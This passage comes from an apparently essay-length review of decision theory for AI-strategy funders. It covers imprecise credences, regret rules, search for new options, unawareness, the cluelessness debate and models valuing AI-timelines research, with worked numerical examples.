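Molinari defends imprecise beliefs by separating the value of evidence from any theory of choices made over time. On this account, people value evidence if they defer to their informed selves, who have seen it and updated on it. You defer to someone if, on learning that they find a bet favourable according to every member of their credal set, you would find it favourable too. This doesn't require you to adopt their range of credences. If it did, you would have to give up your credence of 0.5 in heads in the coin puzzle, where you know that the coin is fair but also that your informed self's range will be 0 to 1. Molinari proves that people with imprecise beliefs always defer to their informed selves in this sense. This holds even in the coin puzzle, because after the toss your informed self has no definite view of a bet on heads for you to follow.

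In a practical version of the principle for choices between two options, the agent starts with a default and, once informed, overrides it only if every member prefers the other option. Molinari shows that if an override is possible, every member prefers this rule to always keeping the default. For the two teams, the default would be to fund. Learning the winner never makes every member prefer to decline, so the foundation funds the programme and keeps its 1.2.

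The choice of default can decide whether a study is worth anything. Take the 70% study and the original credal set from 0.3 to 0.7. If the default is to fund, an unfavourable finding overrides it, and the study is worth at least 0.42 according to every member. If the default is to decline, neither finding would change anything and the study is worth nothing. A funder with vague beliefs should therefore decide what it will do if nobody is persuaded before it commissions research. (Molinari leaves open how to extend the principle to more than two options.)

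Nilanjan Das (2023) attributes the conflict to inquiries in which people revise their beliefs unreflectively, so that their later beliefs fail a weak test of fit with their earlier ones. He proposes a rule for making choices over time under which free evidence is again worth having. Ye observes in *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making* that this preserves the value of evidence only for people who follow the rule.

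Ye argues that more evidence can't make people worse off if they are certain to carry out whichever available plan looks best now, because evidence gives them more plans to choose from. Someone who checks a weather forecast can plan to take an umbrella only if it predicts rain, and can still plan to take one regardless. A better forecast adds still more plans. Suppose one forecast is right 90% of the time and another 80%. A person with the better forecast can reproduce the worse one by following it seven times in eight and doing the opposite otherwise, since 0.9 × 7/8 + 0.1 × 1/8 = 0.8, but a person with the worse forecast can't reproduce the better one.

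A foundation of this kind would decide before the lottery that it will fund whichever team wins. That plan is worth 1.2 according to every member, and it is the best available under the maximin rule. Learning the winner's name then does no harm, because the foundation doesn't reconsider the plan.

Ye takes no position on whether rational people must stick to their plans. The more common view in this literature is that they should predict what they will want later and plan around it, since keeping to an old plan can mean acting against their preferences at the time. But organisations have ways to bind themselves that individuals lack. A board could vote in advance on how it will respond to each possible finding, and require a second vote to depart from that response. This is hard to do for strategy research, which often turns up findings that nobody listed beforehand.

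### The case for exact credences

Elga responds by rejecting imprecise beliefs altogether. His argument uses two bets on some claim H, offered one right after the other. Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false. Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5, so rejecting both is foolish. A person with an exact credence and no aversion to risk will always take at least one. But for a person whose credence in H runs from 10% to 80%, each bet by itself might be good or bad. E-admissibility and maximality make each bet optional, so they allow the person to turn down both.

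A foundation that reviews grants one at a time could easily do this. Let H be the claim that an AI takeoff will be fast, and replace the bets with two safety projects, one useful in a fast takeoff and the other in a slow one. A committee that can't agree on the speed of takeoff might reject each project as too speculative, even though funding both would do good at either speed. The foundation could avoid this by considering the projects together, which would also work for Elga's bets if the person could commit to both at the start.

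Elga considers a stricter rule that people should bet as if their credence were the midpoint of their range. For someone whose credence in H ranges from 10% to 80%, a ticket that pays $100 if H is true would then be worth exactly $45. Elga objects that if the evidence is too vague to justify a credence of exactly 45%, it is also too vague to justify a price of exactly $45. For the foundation, the midpoint of 0.5 would give an EVPI of 5 and a firm recommendation to decline the grant, but both results depend on where someone happened to set the ends of the range.

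Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that Elga assumes too much about what rationality demands, and that people with imprecise beliefs can make reasonable sequences of choices. The dispute is partly about whether a sequence of choices can be irrational if each choice was permissible when the person made it. In Elga's example the loss is easy to foresee, so it is hard to accept that the sequence is rational. This is much easier to accept for a foundation that doesn't know which proposals will arrive next year.

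The Effective Altruism Forum post *subjective probabilities should be sharp* relies on Elga to dismiss the cluelessness argument that impartial altruists have no justification for preferring any action to another, because that argument depends on imprecise probabilities. But Elga doesn't claim that the evidence singles out one correct credence, so two people with the same evidence may rationally have different exact credences. Even if Elga is right, trustees with credences of 0.3 and 0.7 still have to make a joint decision, and the analysis of split committees still applies to them.

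### Aversion to ambiguity

People often prefer bets with known odds to bets with unknown odds. In Daniel Ellsberg's famous example, an urn contains 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". No exact credences fit both choices, because the first requires red to be more likely than blue and the second requires the opposite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites some experiments in which this pattern is common and others which suggest that it is rarer than people usually think.

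The maximin rule is an extreme form of this aversion, and it can make information more or less valuable than it would be under a precise credence. If the foundation's credence is exactly 0.6, perfect information is worth 4.8. If the credence is instead anywhere from 0.55 to 0.65, funding is worth only 0.1 in the worst case and perfect information guarantees 5.5, so the foundation would pay up to 5.4 for it. If the range is 0.3 to 0.9, the foundation would decline without information, which is worth 0, and perfect information guarantees only 3, so it would pay up to 3.

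### Minimising regret

Some decision rules use no probabilities. The simplest is to compare the worst outcome of each option, but it is useless for valuing information, because under it even perfect information is worth nothing. Declining guarantees the foundation 0. With perfect information, its worst outcome is still 0, because it would decline if it learned that the briefings do harm.

The minimax regret rule avoids this problem. Under this rule, the foundation chooses the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is another name for opportunity loss. Funding has a regret of 12 if the briefings do harm, and declining has a regret of 10 if they help, so the foundation declines. A perfect test would cut its maximum regret from 10 to 0.

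If a study can be wrong, one can average the regret over its errors in each state of the world and take the higher average. A foundation that acts on the 80% study has an average regret of 2 if the programme is helpful, because it misses the programme 20% of the time, and 2.4 if the programme is harmful, because it funds it 20% of the time. The maximum is therefore 2.4, much lower than 10.

Some of that improvement has nothing to do with information. If the foundation tossed a coin and funded the briefings on heads, its average regret would be 5 if they help and 6 if they harm. By this measure, a coin toss is worth 4. The toss does well because it is a hedge, and the foundation could hedge just as well by running a smaller programme. If benefits and harms scale with size, running the briefings at about 45% of full size caps the regret at 5.45. The second column below gives the fairer comparison:

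| Information | Maximum regret, all or nothing | Maximum regret, any size allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 5.45 |
| A coin toss | 6 | 5.45 |
| 60% study | 4.8 | 4.44 |
| 80% study | 2.4 | 2.31 |
| Perfect test | 0 | 0 |

The largest EVPI at any credence is also 5.45, because the EVPI is an expected regret and the hedge protects against the credence at which that regret is highest.

Minimax regret can also undervalue partial answers. In the earlier example, the briefings helped only if the audience was right and the briefers were skilled, and learning about the audience alone was worth 3. Under minimax regret it is worth nothing, because if the foundation learns that the audience is right, it still doesn't know whether the briefers are skilled, and its maximum regret is still 10. A funder who used this rule to rank research questions might reject every question that would be a useful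 first step.

The rule's choice also depends on which options are on the list. Suppose someone proposes an expanded programme worth +15 if it helps and −30 if it harms. The maximum regret is now 15 for declining, 12 for the original programme and 30 for the expanded one. The foundation therefore switches from declining to funding the original programme, even though it doesn't adopt the expanded one. Ye's argument that more plans can't hurt assumes that a new option never makes a rejected one acceptable, and Ye lists a version of regret theory as an exception. This sensitivity matters particularly for strategy research, where many options are still undiscovered.

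Robust decision making applies regret less strictly. Planners use it under deep uncertainty, when they don't know or can't agree on the model, the probabilities or the values to use. They simulate several plans in many possible futures and record how each plan performs. Then they identify what a plan's failures have in common and revise the plan to cope with those conditions. They usually prefer a plan that does tolerably well in almost every future to one that does best in the future somebody considers most likely. The failures also suggest what to study. If a plan for AI regulation fails mainly in futures where a rival is less than six months behind, then the size of the rival's lag is worth investigating, even if the planners have no agreed probabilities for it.

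Two 2026 models of AI regulation described earlier, Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit and Gan's caps on risk and delay, are also based on worst-case reasoning. Research for a decision-maker who reasons this way is valuable if it moves the end of the range that determines the decision. The foundation's staff would agree to fund the briefings if a study raised the bottom of their range from 0.3 to above 0.545, and would agree to decline if it lowered the top from 0.7 to below 0.545. A study that narrowed the range to between 0.45 and 0.65 would halve the disagreement without changing the decision.

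## Research that may find options nobody has considered

The EVPI of 4.8 is the most that research can be worth only if the foundation's sole options are to fund the briefings or not. Suppose researchers spend a month looking for other ways to inform legislators, and have a 25% chance of finding one worth 30 whether or not the briefings would have helped. If they find it, the foundation gains 28.8 over the 1.2 it expects from the briefings. The search is therefore worth 0.25 × 28.8 = 7.2 before subtracting its cost, which is more than the 4.8 the foundation would gain from resolving every uncertainty on its list.

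A new consideration can have the same effect. Suppose somebody points out that briefed legislators might decide to fund a national race to build advanced AI, which nobody at the foundation had thought of. The foundation gives this a 10% chance, values it at −80, and keeps its old odds for the remaining 90%. Funding is now worth

0.9 × 1.2 − 0.1 × 80 = −6.92

so the foundation declines, and by its revised beliefs the remark has saved it 6.92. Because the EVPI covers only the options and states already listed, it puts no limit on what an extra one might be worth.

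### When to stop looking

*Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) presents an economic model of how long to search for a better option. A searcher called Pandora faces several closed boxes, each of which costs something to open and contains an uncertain reward. She can stop at any time, and keeps only the best reward she has found. Each box has a reservation price, which is the sure reward that would leave her indifferent between taking it and opening the box. She should open the boxes in descending order of reservation price, and stop when the best reward she has found is worth more than the reservation price of every closed box.

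If a box costs *c* to open and contains a reward *R* with probability *p* and otherwise nothing, and there is no delay, its reservation price is

z = R − c/p

Suppose each investigation costs 1 and has a 10% chance of finding an option worth 20. If the best known option is worth *y*, one more investigation gains 0.1 × (20 − *y*) on average. This is more than the cost of 1 only if *y* is below 10, so searching is worthwhile only until the best known option is worth 10. This threshold is the reservation price, 20 − 1/0.1 = 10.

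The foundation's best option is worth 1.2, so one investigation has a net value of 0.1 × 18.8 − 1 = 0.88. If the foundation had an unlimited supply of independent leads, it should search until it succeeded. That would take ten investigations on average, for a net value of 20 − 10 = 10, which is 8.8 more than its current best option. With only five leads, the gain is about 3.6. A search for new options is worth most to a funder whose present options are poor, unlike a study of the briefings' sign, which is worth most to a funder near the decision threshold.

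Searching is also worth more when payoffs are heavy-tailed, which means that a few rare, very large values make up much of the total. The investigations in this table all cost 1 and find something worth 2 on average:

| Chance of success | Value of the option found | Reservation price |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 2 |
| 10% | 20 | 10 |
| 1% | 200 | 100 |

A funder who already has an option worth 5 should ignore the first kind of investigation and pay for the other two. The funder keeps only the best option, so a failed investigation costs only its fee, however bad the rejected option is.

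Weitzman gives an example in which this reverses the obvious order of research. An organisation can develop two technologies but will use only one. Alpha costs 15 and after one period saves either 100 or 55, with equal probability. Omega costs 20 and after two periods saves 240 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. At 10% interest per period, alpha alone is worth 55.5 and omega alone 19.7. Developing omega first is still slightly better (56.3 against 55.9), because the organisation never has to pay for alpha if omega works. The example fits a funder who will adopt a single plan better than one who will back several at once, since finding one good plan doesn't end the second funder's search.

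*We Need Holistic AI Macrostrategy* uses heavy tails to argue for more macrostrategy research. Its author expects the best AI interventions to be over 100 times as effective as the median one. That is a guess, and guesses about rare successes are hard to check. If the true chance in the last row of the table were 0.5% instead of 1%, the reservation price would fall from 100 to 0. But a researcher could hardly tell the two chances apart, because the probability of 100 failures in a row is 61% if the chance of success is 0.5% and 37% if it is 1%.

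Weitzman acknowledged that the rule depends heavily on the model's assumptions, and two later papers changed some of them. Adam (1999), in *Learning while Searching for the Best Alternative*, shows that reservation prices still work for many searchers who learn about their odds as they go. Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, lets the searcher take a box without looking inside, as funders do when they adopt a plan without studying it, and finds that both the best order for opening boxes and the stopping point can change.

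Learning about the odds matters a lot in strategy research, where there may be nothing left to find. Suppose the foundation's researchers have a credence of 0.8 that each investigation has a 10% chance of success, and 0.2 that there is nothing to find. Each failure makes the second possibility more likely. After twelve failures in a row, their credence that there is anything to find falls to about 0.53, and a thirteenth investigation is no longer worth its cost.

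### Models of unawareness

Pandora knows how many boxes there are and what they might contain, but not what is in them. Unawareness means not having thought of some of the options or outcomes that matter, so an unaware person can't write down the odds.

*Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) models how people's beliefs change when they think of something new. Ordinary Bayesian learning only rules possibilities out, so it cannot add one. In Karni and Vierø's model, each possibility, or state, specifies which consequence each available act would have, so two acts and two consequences make four states. Adding a third consequence would make nine states, and adding a third act instead would make eight.

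People can also discover that a familiar act causes a consequence they already knew about. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. The mosquitoes that carry yellow fever bred in the bowls, so the precaution spread the disease.

In Karni and Vierø's model, adding new states lowers the probabilities of the old ones proportionally, so their relative odds stay the same. The foundation followed this rule when it heard about the national race. Its credences that the briefings help or harm fell from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.54 and 0.36, with 0.10 going to the new possibility. The rule gives the 0.54 and 0.36 only after someone has supplied the 0.10, and it gives no advance indication that there will be a new possibility to add.

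Steele and Stefánsson argue in *Beyond Uncertainty* that the proportional rule has counterexamples and that new awareness can radically change beliefs. For instance, the foundation might discover that industry lobbyists visit every legislator soon after a briefing. This would probably make harm more likely relative to help, so the old ratio of 1.5 would no longer be right.

Quiggin (2013), in *The value of information and the value of awareness*, asks what becoming aware is worth. Suppose a fund has to prepare for an AI takeoff that is equally likely to be fast or slow. Preparing for only one kind pays 2 if that kind happens and 0 otherwise. If the fund has never thought of a slow takeoff, it prepares only for a fast one and gets 1 on average. If it knew which was coming, it would get 2. Awareness and information together are therefore worth 1, and how this splits between them depends on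 how well one plan can cover both cases:

| Payoff of the best plan for both cases | Value of awareness | Value of information |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Nearly 2 | Nearly 1 | Nearly 0 |

Quiggin proves that, in general, the sum of the value of information and the value of awareness stays the same as long as the best payoff in each state doesn't change. The fund should pay for forecasts of takeoff speed if preparations for fast and slow takeoff compete for the same money, but if one plan can serve for both, it gains more from somebody who thinks of the case it hadn't considered.

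Only someone who already has both cases in mind can fill in this table. An adviser could use it to decide what to tell a client, but the fund can't use it to value something it hasn't thought of. The result also depends on what unaware people do. In another version of Quiggin's model, a person who doesn't distinguish the two states considers only plans that pay the same in both. That person already has the best hedge, so awareness is worth nothing.

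Unawareness can make information harmful. Galanis (2015), in *The value of information under unawareness*, shows that this can happen to a single person who has correct credences about everything they are aware of, because they misread what their own changing awareness reveals. Good's theorem about free evidence therefore needs another condition.

Steele and Stefánsson are more interested in people who suspect they are missing something. They add a column headed "??" to the decision table, for possibilities the decision-maker expects to exist but can't describe. Their main example is solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. A policymaker might prefer to go ahead in every case she can describe and still decide against it. They infer that she must expect the unknown cases to be bad enough to outweigh the rest.

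The foundation can do a similar calculation. If it thinks the "??" column has a probability of 0.1, funding the briefings is worthwhile only if

0.9 × 1.2 + 0.1 × u > 0

where *u* is the average value of funding in the unknown cases compared with declining. The break-even point is −10.8, nearly as bad as the harm it already fears. This replaces a vague worry with a definite question, but the 0.1 and the answer to the question are still matters of judgement. Steele and Stefánsson suggest expecting more surprises in situations that are new or complex, and count radical technological change as a prime example.

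Philosophers disagree about whether modelling the discovery of new options requires a new theory. De Canson argues in *The Nature of Awareness Growth* that becoming aware of something means drawing finer distinctions between possibilities, and that standard Bayesian theory can already represent this.

### Estimating the rate of discovery

A crucial consideration is one that would overturn the case for a plan, for example by showing that the plan does more harm than good. *Unawareness as a computational constraint* (West, 2026) gives the example of a campaign against eating beef. People who give up beef partly switch to smaller animals, which spend more days in factory farms per calorie, so the campaign could increase the total number of days animals spend there. To apply the search rule to strategy research, a funder needs to know how often researchers find crucial considerations.

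80,000 Hours cites several successes, including AI welfare, as evidence that macrostrategy research has influence. It credits Toby Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill with first emphasising the interests of all future generations when comparing global problems. It also traces the field of wild animal welfare to researchers such as Yew-Kwang Ng, an economist at Monash University.

The list shows that such discoveries happen, but not how often, because it leaves out the failures. Three successes from 30 investigations would produce the same list as three from 3,000, but the estimated chance of success in the search rule would be 10% in the first case and 0.1% in the second. If each investigation costs 1, a find in the second case would have to be worth more than 1,000 to justify looking.

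80,000 Hours also chose examples that it now considers important, and some of those may turn out to be mistakes. Other people might have raised the same issues a few years later, in which case the researchers only raised them sooner. Ng's case suggests that some discoveries come from ordinary academic work, so they may not depend on funding dedicated macrostrategy groups.

One commenter on the essay by Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson thought researchers had almost exhausted the crucial considerations they could reliably find. The commenter believed many more exist but doubted that people sitting at desks would find them, and expected useful strategic work to look more like executives debating in a meeting than like Newton developing his mechanics. They added that Convergence could prove this wrong by producing valuable strategy research within a few years. Kristoffersson hoped to do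 so, but warned that foundational research may take longer to produce useful results.

Researchers have raised new topics since then. 80,000 Hours mentions gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence to AI systems, and the "intelligence curse". But the commenter could reply that these develop older worries about losing control of AI. The dispute is hard to settle by counting because nobody has agreed on what to count. New research topics are much easier to find than considerations that reverse a funder's decision, and only the latter clearly have the kind of value the commenter had in mind.

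West tries to estimate the chance of another reversal from how much a person's own view has moved so far. Let *v* be the current estimate of how much better one option is than another. Let *R* be the total squared movement still to be expected if the person kept thinking. If the person can't predict the direction of those changes, then

P(sign flips) ≤ 1 / [1 + (|v| / √R)²]

For the briefings, *v* is 1.2. Suppose successive arguments have moved the foundation's estimate by 4, 2, 1 and 0.5. If the movements keep halving, *R* is about 0.083 and the chance of a reversal is at most 5.5%, so the foundation can reasonably stop thinking and decide.

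This depends on West's assumption that people tend to think of the biggest considerations first. If people think of them in no particular order, the next four might be as large as the last four. *R* would then be at least 21.25, and the bound would be no lower than 94%, which is useless. West defends the assumption partly by analogy with the chess engine Stockfish, which searches longer when its choice of best move keeps changing than when it is stable. A reader objected that chess engines learn from a huge number of similar positions, whereas the future may not resemble anything people have seen. West replied that the formula holds regardless but agreed that the estimate of *R* deserves some scepticism.

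The estimate also covers only considerations that people could work out from facts they already have. In West's experience, the most compelling reversals come from new facts about the world.

West's evidence includes how hard it is to find clear reversals in the past. Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher who thinks they have been common, had suggested that early efforts to raise awareness of AI risk once seemed robustly good. In *What's the clearest example of a complex cluelessness sign flip*, West disagrees, guessing that most people involved were unsure from the start whether the efforts were good or bad. West wants cases where people were confident that something was good and later became confident that it was bad. This test is strict, because it would exclude a funder who moved from mildly favouring a grant to mildly opposing it, even though the funder's decision would have changed.

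Looking outside AI strategy might give a better estimate. *Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni, 2026) proposes testing forecasting methods in fields where people have discovered crucial considerations at different rates, to see which methods remain reliable as discoveries become more frequent. The results may not carry over to AI, but they would include the failures that a list of successes omits.

### Is research a safe choice?

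Some funders think they can't tell whether any direct attempt to improve the far future does more good than harm. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill suggest that such funders can still do something useful by paying for research into what would help, or by saving their money for people who will know more. Someone who knows more can still choose whatever the funder would have chosen today, so either option seems to risk little.

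DiGiovanni's argument from unawareness threatens even this modest plan. It has three steps:

1. To prefer one act to another on impartial grounds, a person needs reason to expect that a fully informed version of themselves would assign it the higher expected value.
2. If the person's picture of the consequences is vague enough, they have no such reason in either direction.
3. Because so much lies outside anyone's awareness, the picture is that vague for every pair of acts.

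DiGiovanni concludes that impartial concern for everyone, at all times and places, gives no reason to prefer any act to any other. Other values, such as honesty and compassion, can still guide people. DiGiovanni rejects the objection that unknown good and bad effects cancel out, arguing that finding a new consideration changes what one should expect about those still hidden, so there is no reason to think they balance exactly. The known considerations may also be a biased sample, for example towards ideas that people find interesting.

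Research has unknown effects too. A foundation that saves its money while it studies the problem may lead others to do the same, and all of them could miss a chance that won't come again. The topics it studies will shape what its staff think of later, and might lead them to a worse plan than they would otherwise have chosen. These harms sound as far-fetched as many of the benefits of research on the far future. A funder who accepts DiGiovanni's second step can't dismiss them just because nobody intends them.

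*A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument* (2026) gives the most direct defence of research. It compares choosing option A now with learning first and then choosing between A and B. A better-informed chooser will think whichever option they choose is at least as good as A, since A was still available. The funder can therefore know that every better-informed chooser would approve of learning first, without knowing what any of them will learn. This argument resembles the proof of Good's theorem, but it doesn't need a list of possible findings.

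The essay requires that learning not remove any options and not have side effects large enough to dominate the comparison. In each of DiGiovanni's examples, one of these conditions fails. A cheap, quick study that the foundation keeps to itself comes close to meeting both, while a widely read report on which country leads in AI clearly doesn't. But if the far future matters most, even a private study's side effects might be large compared with its benefits, and the essay doesn't show otherwise.

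Greaves and MacAskill have also replied to the general argument. They think unawareness is no more fundamental a problem than ordinary uncertainty, since in both cases people lack information and can still weigh the possibilities. DiGiovanni answers that under ordinary uncertainty people can at least say what they are weighing.

The researcher Richard Ngo objects that people are also unaware of many things when they make everyday decisions, yet nobody concludes that they are clueless about those. DiGiovanni replies that everyday choices rest on familiar mechanisms and a record of success, so judging them doesn't depend on arbitrary guesses about the missing details. That seems right for buying a house but is less clear for the foundation's briefings, where some effects would appear within a year and others might take centuries. *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* goes further and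 likens the worry to radical scepticism, which would leave people with almost no beliefs.

In August 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum held a competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument. It drew 76 essays, but *Results* (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026) reports that none significantly changed the minds of the three judges, who included DiGiovanni.

One of the prize-winning essays, by Magnus Vinding, supports research by treating preferences as a matter of degree. One of its formulas takes the range of expected values for each option, subtracts one midpoint from the other, and divides by the sum of the half-widths. Under the credal set from 0.3 to 0.7, funding the briefings is worth between −5.4 and 3.4. Compared with declining, it scores −1 / 4.4 ≈ −0.23, a weak preference against funding. A study worth between −1 and 3, after allowing for unforeseen side effects, would score 1 / 2 = 0.5.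 Jesse Clifton, another of the judges, objected that the ends of such ranges are hopelessly fuzzy. The score depends on those ends, so if the study's range were −3 to 3, it would score 0.

Jim Buhler's entry, *The Train to Arbitraryland*, suggests a way to find where the third step of DiGiovanni's argument starts to hold. Buhler begins with an easy case, a button that would certainly cause a catastrophe, and proposes adding realistic complications one at a time until the comparison becomes arbitrary. A funder could do the same with research, starting with a free, private study that is certain to finish before the decision and adding cost, delay and publication.

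DiGiovanni points out that a funder who rejects the first step, and is content to set aside effects they are clueless about, should arguably favour causes with near-term benefits. A funder who accepts the first step but insists on forming a best guess about all the consequences should consider as many strange and distant considerations as possible, and so has the strongest reason to pay for research that looks for more of them.

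## Models of what better AI timelines would be worth to funders

AI timelines are forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Researchers have probably modelled the decision value of timelines in more detail than that of any other strategy question, partly because the decision is easy to write down. Every funder already has to choose how much money to spend now and how much to keep for later, so a modeller doesn't have to guess at options nobody has thought of.

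### Cook's model

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models a single funder who controls all of the about $4 billion set aside for making artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well. AGI is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. Each year the funder spends some of the money on safety research and some on gaining influence over AI developers. The rest grows by 20% a year at first and by 8.5% a year after a decade.

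Research and influence together determine how prepared the funder is when AGI arrives. The chance of success rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve. Money saved buys more later, but it may come too late if AGI arrives soon. A program searches for the spending schedule with the highest chance of success, averaged over possible arrival dates and discounted by 2% a year, partly because another catastrophe might come first.

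The best spending schedule depends heavily on the timelines. At medium difficulty, AGI would have a 10% chance of going well if it arrived immediately. In that case, the funder should spend about 30% of its capital a year until 2030 if the median arrival date is 2030, 12% if it is 2040, and 10% if it is 2050. If success is harder, the rate is 35% for a 2030 median and 8% for a 2040 median.

Two months later, Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines*, used the model to value information about timelines. Cook took a "short" forecast with a median of 2027 and a "medium" forecast with a median of 2039, which came from the forecasting site Metaculus. He found the best schedule for each, then calculated how each schedule would do if the other forecast were correct. A second version of the model replaces money with the capacity of a team or community, which each year can either build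 itself up (by hiring and training, for instance) or "crunch", using up capacity on direct work. These are the results at medium difficulty:

| Version | Correct forecast | Chance of success, wrong schedule | Chance of success, right schedule | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Short | 0.178 | 0.213 | 20% |
| Money | Medium | 0.127 | 0.172 | 35% |
| Capacity | Short | 0.113 | 0.134 | 18% |
| Capacity | Medium | 0.148 | 0.217 | 45% |

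Cook's opening summary swaps the two directions, but the detailed results agree with the table. In both versions, mistaken confidence in short timelines does more harm than mistaken confidence in medium ones. A funder who spends most of the money by 2030 has little left if AGI arrives in 2039, and has given up years of investment growth.

The gains are largest when success is hard and the funder is wrongly confident in short timelines. They are smallest when success is easy, probably because almost any schedule then works well. Cook finds little or no gain from changing the schedule when the funder's credence in the short forecast moves by less than 10 percentage points.

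### From a correct update to an expected value

Each percentage in the table is the gain if the update is correct, which a funder can't count on before doing the research. Someone with a credence of 0.9 in the short forecast would gain 35% by learning that the medium forecast is right, but expects to learn this only one time in ten.

The four chances of success are enough for a rough calculation. With a credence of 0.9 in the short forecast, the short schedule has an expected value of

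0.9 × 0.213 + 0.1 × 0.127 ≈ 0.2044

If the funder could first learn which forecast is right, the expected value would be

0.9 × 0.213 + 0.1 × 0.172 ≈ 0.2089

The difference is 0.0045, or about 2% of what the funder already expects. At a credence of 0.5 the same calculation gives a gain of 10%, and the gain peaks at about 11% when the credence is 0.56, the decision threshold between the two schedules. These figures are too high, because an undecided funder can choose a schedule between the two, which may do better than either. On the other hand, "perfect information" here means learning which forecast is right, and learning the actual year would be worth more.

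Real research would only shift the credence. Cook points out that people can't expect their own credence to rise or fall on average. In Cook's example, someone at 0.6 has a 1/4 chance of staying there, a 1/4 chance of moving to 0.2 and a 1/2 chance of moving to 0.8. If only the two schedules in the table are available, this person starts on the short one and would switch only at 0.2. Switching would then gain 0.029, so the research's EVSI before any costs is a quarter of that, about 0.007, or 4%.

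A gain of a few per cent in the chance of success can be worth a lot of money to a large funder. In Cook and Corlouer's base case, a 10% larger starting budget raises the chance of success by 4.7%. On that scale, the confident funder's 2% gain is worth about as much as an extra $200 million. The comparison is loose, since the base case has a higher chance of success than any in the table, but it shows why a very large funder might pay for timelines research that has only a small chance of changing its plans. The same percentage gain would be worth much less to someone with $1 million to give away.

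### Why small updates are worth so little

A simpler model shows why a shift of 10 points does so little. Suppose AGI will arrive either early or late, and only the money spent in the period when it arrives does any good. The funder has a budget of 1 and spends a share *x* of it early. The benefit is the natural logarithm of the amount spent in the period that counts, so each doubling of spending adds the same benefit. If the funder's credence in early arrival is *p*, the expected benefit is

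p · ln x + (1 − p) · ln(1 − x)

This is highest when *x* = *p*, so a funder with a credence of 0.6 in early arrival should spend 60% of the budget early. Moving from a credence of *q* to a correct credence of *p*, and changing the budget to match, gains

p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

A credence is correct here if the evidence supports it. Moving from 0.5 to a correct 0.6 gains 0.6 × ln 1.2 + 0.4 × ln 0.8 ≈ 0.020, as much as a 2% larger budget would. Moving from 0.5 to a correct 0.9 gains 0.368, as much as a 44% larger budget would. The second shift is four times as large as the first and gains 18 times as much.

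The reason is that an even split is already close to the best one for a credence of 0.6. At an even split, an extra dollar does 1.2 units of expected good if spent early and 0.8 if spent late, so moving the first dollar from late to early gains 0.4. The gain from each further dollar is smaller, and it reaches zero once a tenth of the budget has moved. The gain averages about 0.2 over that tenth of the budget, for a total of about 0.02. If the correct credence is 0.9, four times as much money has to move, and the first dollar gains four times as much.

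The result for the briefing programme was different because the foundation had to fund all of it or none, so a study that was right 55% of the time was worth nothing. For a funder who can divide a budget and initially thinks early and late arrival are equally likely, a study of arrival timing that is right 55% of the time is worth 0.005, about half a per cent of the budget. One that is right 80% of the time is worth 0.193.

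In this model, a mistaken update loses at least as much as the same update would gain if it were correct. If 0.5 was right, moving to 0.6 loses 0.020 and moving to 0.9 loses 0.511, which is equivalent to throwing away 40% of the budget. A funder who becomes nearly certain after reading a persuasive essay therefore needs to be quite sure that the essay justifies that confidence.

Cook's own model is less smooth than this. Its S-shaped curve can make it worth saving until there is enough money to reach the steep part, or spending quickly if the steep part is already within reach. In the version with money, a small rise in credence at some points moves spending much earlier.

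### Inputs that are out of date

Cook and Corlouer name the FTX Foundation as one of the main funders of AI safety. Its parent company went bankrupt in November 2022, a few weeks after their model appeared and before Cook extended it. Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders were spending no more than 3% of their capital a year, far below the best rate under either forecast. Cook therefore thought that funders should spend faster whatever they believed about timelines. Better timelines in 2022 could have helped funders decide how much faster to spend, but probably would not have changed whether they should speed up.

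The forecasts have changed too. *Timelines to what?* (tlevin, 2026) gives the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's views as roughly a 25% chance of fully automated AI research by September 2028 and a 50% chance by March 2031. This milestone isn't quite the same as AGI, but a spending model depends on the number of years left, and Greenblatt's median is nearly five years away, about as far off as the median in Cook's short forecast was in December 2022. A funder who agrees with Greenblatt is now in roughly the same position as Cook's short-timelines funder. If so, the most valuable discovery would be that AI will take much longer, because a fast spending schedule does badly in that case.

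Views on timelines can also reverse before a funder finishes revising its budget. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin describes researching why people's timelines were getting longer, only for the mood to reverse as he was finishing. If each swing moves a funder's credence by 10 points and half the swings are mistaken, the simple model suggests that following all of them gains nothing on balance, even before counting the losses from changing plans.

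Cook's model may need the most correction in how it treats the growth of money. It uses one growth path for both forecasts, but much of the money for AI safety now comes from or is held in shares of AI companies. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) predicts that such investments will do best if timelines are short, when the AI safety community would be rich but unable to spend most of its money well in time.

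Even if all these inputs were replaced, the structure of the model would still be in doubt. In an earlier model, *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, the best spending rate never rises above 5% a year, even with an aggressive timeline, while in Cook and Corlouer's it reaches 35%. That gap is wider than the one between Cook and Corlouer's schedules for 2030 and 2040, so a funder might learn more from finding out why the two models differ than from another forecast. Both models also assume that all donors act as a single donor. A donor with only a tenth of the money would have to consider what the others are about to do, and might respond to a forecast by funding whichever period they had neglected.

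### Does timelines research change decisions?

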